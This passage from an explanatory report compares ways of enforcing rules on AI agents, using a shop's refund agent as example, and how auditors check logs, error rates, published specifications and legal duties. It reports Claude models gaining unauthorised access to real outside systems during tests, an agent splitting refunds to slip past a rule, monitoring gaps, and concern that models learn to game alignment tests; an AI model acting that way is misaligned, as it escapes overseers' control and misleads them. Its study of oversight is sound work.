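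The shop can also simulate any number of large refunds and make them half of the refund agent's practice cases, whereas a hospital cannot invent patients with a rare mutation. Rarity is therefore a weaker argument against training R2 into the agent than against training a network on the POLE rule. It remains a strong argument for a monitor when nobody has thought to simulate the case.

Rules outside the network are also easier to replace. Dai and colleagues estimate that a full update after a change in the guidelines would take three to five working days and would not require retraining the networks. The method in *Combining Abstract Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2025), which interprets event logs from business processes, also enforces its rules only at runtime, so analysts can use different rules with the same model in different sessions.

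### Both methods on one language model

When a language model is both trained and restricted, how much the second method adds depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. In one experiment, blocking a list of offensive words added little once GPT-2 had been trained with a constraint loss, because a word list defines toxicity poorly. In another, Anthropic's first classifiers stopped most of a set of attacks designed to get past Claude's safety training.

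Training can also make a hard constraint less disruptive, as it did when researchers rewarded Qwen-2.5-32B for writing programs that a TypeScript constraint would accept. A monitor for R2 should likewise delay a refund agent less if the agent has learned to run the identity check first, because the monitor will rarely have to intervene.

The shop can test this on its own agent by running the original and the trained model, each with and without the monitor, on the same simulated cases. These should include many large refunds and some customers who fail the identity check. If every payment passes through the monitor and the specification is right, neither monitored version will violate R2. The shop can then compare those two versions on how many legitimate refunds each completes and how often the monitor blocks a call. With 300 legitimate large refunds per version, a difference between 80%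 and 90% completed would be far larger than chance would normally produce.

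## Showing an auditor that a rule holds

The shop may conclude from its own tests that its agent follows the three rules. An outside auditor, such as an accountant or a regulator's inspector, has to use records to decide whether it does, and each enforcement method leaves different records.

### Applied, obeyed and right

A shop that tells its auditor "R2 holds" could mean any of three things:

- The shop applied R2: its check ran on every refund over $500.
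- The agent obeyed R2: no such refund went out before a successful identity check.
- R2 was the right rule: as written, it prevents what the shop wanted to prevent.

Each claim can be true without the others. If the monitor was down for a week but the agent still ran every identity check, the agent obeyed R2 even though the shop didn't apply it. If the monitor warned the agent and then let a repeated call through, the shop applied R2, but the agent may still have broken it. If the agent split a $620 refund into two of $310, the shop applied R2 and the agent obeyed it, but the rule had a gap.

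| Method | What the auditor can inspect | Evidence that the shop applied the rule | Evidence that the agent obeyed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Loss or reward definition, training data, test results | Training records, for practice cases only | Tests on a sample of cases |
| Constrained decoding | The grammar and the software that applies it | Settings recorded with each reply | The finished files, which a program can check in full |
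| Symbolic monitor | Rule text, version history, log of verdicts | The log, compared with payment records | The rule, run again over the recorded events |
| Classifier guard | Threshold, measured error rates, log of scores | The log, compared with the messages sent | An estimate from labelled samples |

The table doesn't show whether the rule was the right one. To judge that, the auditor has to compare the rule with the shop's policy, the law and customers' complaints. This is easiest when the enforced rule is written as readable text, as with a grammar or a monitor. A reward definition is readable too, but an agent trained on it may have learned something else.

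### Test results and explanations

For an agent trained on R3, the auditor can read the grader's instructions to see what the shop was trying to teach. Tests are needed to check whether the agent learned it, and they put a limit on the violation rate only for the version tested and for similar cases. The auditor should therefore confirm that the shop tested the model it now runs. This can be done by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from the file of weights, because changing any weight almost certainly changes the hash. A shop that rents its model can't compute a hash, and *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that suppliers may serve compressed versions of a model without disclosing it.

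Developers sometimes offer explanations of individual predictions as further evidence that a rule holds. A common method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed. When Kumar applied it to cases where the earthquake models broke a rule, the input responsible could rank last of the four. Kumar also cites a proof that SHAP can give zero importance to an input that matters. An auditor who relied on SHAP could therefore clear a model that a formal verifier would fail.

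### Grammars and error rates

R1 is the easiest rule to audit. A program can count the decisions in every case file, so the auditor doesn't need to take a sample or know how the shop enforced the rule. The grammar still helps explain any failures. The auditor should ask what happens when the agent runs out of tokens halfway through a file, and whether the software ever falls back to unconstrained generation after a timeout.

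R3 is harder because the log of a classifier guard records alarms, and the number of alarms differs from the number of violations. Let $a$ be the share of messages the guard flags, $c$ the share of violations it catches, $f$ the share of acceptable messages it wrongly flags, and $v$ the true violation rate. Then

$$a=cv+f(1-v),\quad\text{so}\quad v=\frac{a-f}{c-f}$$

Suppose the guard read 20,000 draft refusals and flagged 280, or 1.4%. In testing, it caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 0.5% of acceptable refusals. The formula then gives a violation rate of about 1%, or 201 refusals, of which the guard missed about 20. But if the guard caught only half of this agent's violations, the same 280 flags would imply 364 violations, of which 182 reached customers. The log is the same in both cases, so the auditor's conclusion depends almost entirely on the measured error rates.

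A random sample of refusals that the guard passed can help distinguish the two cases. If people label 300, they should find about 0.3 violations on average in the first case and 2.8 in the second. Finding none would be unsurprising in the first case but would happen only about 6% of the time in the second.

### What a complete log can miss

The monitor for R2 leaves the best records, because the auditor can run the rule again over the logged events. To do this correctly, the auditor needs to know which version of the rule was in force when each event happened. If the shop lowered the limit to $300 on 1 June, a $400 refund without a check was allowed on 31 May and forbidden a day later.

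The monitor's log contains only events that reached the monitor. Suppose it holds 405 correct verdicts on large refunds for March, while the payment provider's statement lists 412 such refunds. The other seven might have gone out through a new store-credit function, a script or a member of staff. An auditor couldn't find them from the log alone, so the auditor should start with the payments and look for a verdict on each one.

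Logs also need to distinguish missing checks from passed ones. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), which evaluates specifications that AI systems write, stores each result with its scope and status, so that a timeout or a failed evaluator doesn't count as a score of zero. A monitor's log can make the opposite error and count a missing check as a pass. If the software records a timeout as "no violation found", the log will show no violations for as long as a broken identity service makes the checks time out.

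A lack of alarms can also mean that the guard isn't running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that the company had not noticed earlier. Comparing daily counts of messages sent and messages checked would expose such a gap, as long as the counts come from separate systems.

Even when the log contains the violation, someone has to find it. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the AI agent Anthropic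 used to search for relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring, but the search could still have missed an incident if the first scan missed the signs or Claude misjudged the transcript.

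A log of tool calls also doesn't show whether the agent told customers the truth. Elkoussy and Perez can test part of this with a rule that every name, file path or number in the final answer must appear in some tool result. For the refund agent, this would catch a message quoting a refund amount that appears nowhere in the records, but not one quoting an amount that belongs to a different order.

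### Testing models against published rules

Some AI developers publish the rules their models should follow, which lets outsiders test compliance without seeing internal records. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested models against 118 such statements: 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 that Google's researchers wrote in 2022 for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. They used GPT-4.1 to generate situations in which each statement would matter and write prompts for them. They kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in total, chosen to draw out both compliant and non-compliant replies. Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts, and grading models judged whether each reply met the statement.

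The main measure used each company's own model as the grader. The researchers regard this as a minimum standard, since a model should at least follow its developer's rules as judged by the developer's own grader. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. Averaging the verdicts of three graders from different companies gave similar results, so favouritism by the graders probably explains little of the difference. Google's score is the hardest to interpret, because the researchers tested its Gemini models against rules written for a much earlier system.

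The researchers deliberately chose prompts that would produce a mixture of results, so these scores don't measure how often the models break rules in ordinary use. The scores also give little information about any single rule. With 20 prompts, a score of 75% has a margin of error of roughly 19 points, and even a perfect score is compatible with a violation rate of up to 14% on similar prompts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking is out of date.

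One of OpenAI's statements is close to R3 and asks for refusals of about one sentence that are never preachy. OpenAI's GPT models did well on it and most others did badly. Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's rules better overall, but their refusals were often long and included comments that could seem judgemental. An auditor who saw only the average would have missed this. The statement also combines length with tone, so a long but courteous refusal fails it, and the score doesn't measure R3 alone.

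A test can also reveal a badly written rule. Another statement requires the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and a disclaimer about its lack of expertise. Most models scored poorly on it. In one example, the graders marked replies non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved the person's life. The researchers blame both the statement's wording and the graders' narrow reading of it. Using those verdicts as a training reward would have taught the model to withhold the instructions.

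SpecEval covers single replies, so it offers no evidence about rules like R2. The researchers leave longer conversations to future work.

### METR's review of Anthropic

An auditor with inside access can go further, as METR's work on Anthropic shows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers, among other risks, catastrophic harm from misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developer would reject. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to plan something harmful without leaving signs in their written reasoning, and that several kinds of catastrophic harm would probably be mitigated. An appendix describes the monitoring of internal use, which includes reviewing logs afterwards and blocking some actions.

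Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

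The reviewers read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence was accurate. However, the reviewers relied solely on the internal report, so they were judging Anthropic's description of its monitoring and not the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

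The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects to the argument that monitoring would catch a misaligned model at least once before it did serious harm. Anthropic had not noticed the open internet connection in its cybersecurity tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. He also doubts the claim that harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment would probably be mitigated, since a company that has failed to detect a problem is unlikely to have contained it. But he credits Anthropic with revealing mistakes it could have kept to itself.

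In November METR assessed another part of the report with much more access, including extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public still could not check the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

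These reviewers had a harder task than the shop's auditor, who can test R2 against a list of payments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies report alignment test results, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game those tests.

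### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets logging and accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An online shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a loan agent with very similar rules could.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The Act sets no general numerical limit, such as a maximum violation rate.

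These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Neither article gives priority to training or checking. A company can log a trained agent's events without a monitor, and a company with a monitor still has to state how accurate the whole system is. A symbolic monitor makes the logging duty easier to meet because it already needs a record of events. Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to giving priority to one approach, because it requires providers to reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, and to add control measures where appropriate for risks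 they can't eliminate. But a developer could reasonably count a monitor inside the payment service as part of the design.

Illinois instead requires audits of whole companies. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies however a developer enforces its rules. The shop is not such a developer, though the supplier of its model may be. An audit of the supplier would not show whether the shop's agent obeys R2, because that depends on the shop's own tools and records.

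### Readable rules that don't work

An auditor can inspect much more of a monitor than of a trained model, and so may come to treat readable rules as better ones. Suppose the shop responds by enforcing R3 with a list of 40 insulting words. The list fits on one page, its version history is complete and every verdict in the log applies the list correctly, but the agent can still insult customers without using any of the words.

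The same thing happened in the GPT-2 experiment with toxic language. Further training with a constraint loss helped much more than blocking a list of words, but nobody can read the effect of that training in the weights, so an auditor who valued readability above results would have chosen the word list.

The best argument for readable rules is that people can find their faults by reading them. Anyone who looks at the shop's 40 words can soon think of an insult that gets past them, whereas finding a similar gap in a trained model takes many tests. Reading a rule is therefore a good way to judge whether it is the right one. But to estimate how often refusals insult customers, the auditor needs a random sample of the refusals customers received, labelled by people who don't know which ones the guard flagged or had the agent rewrite.
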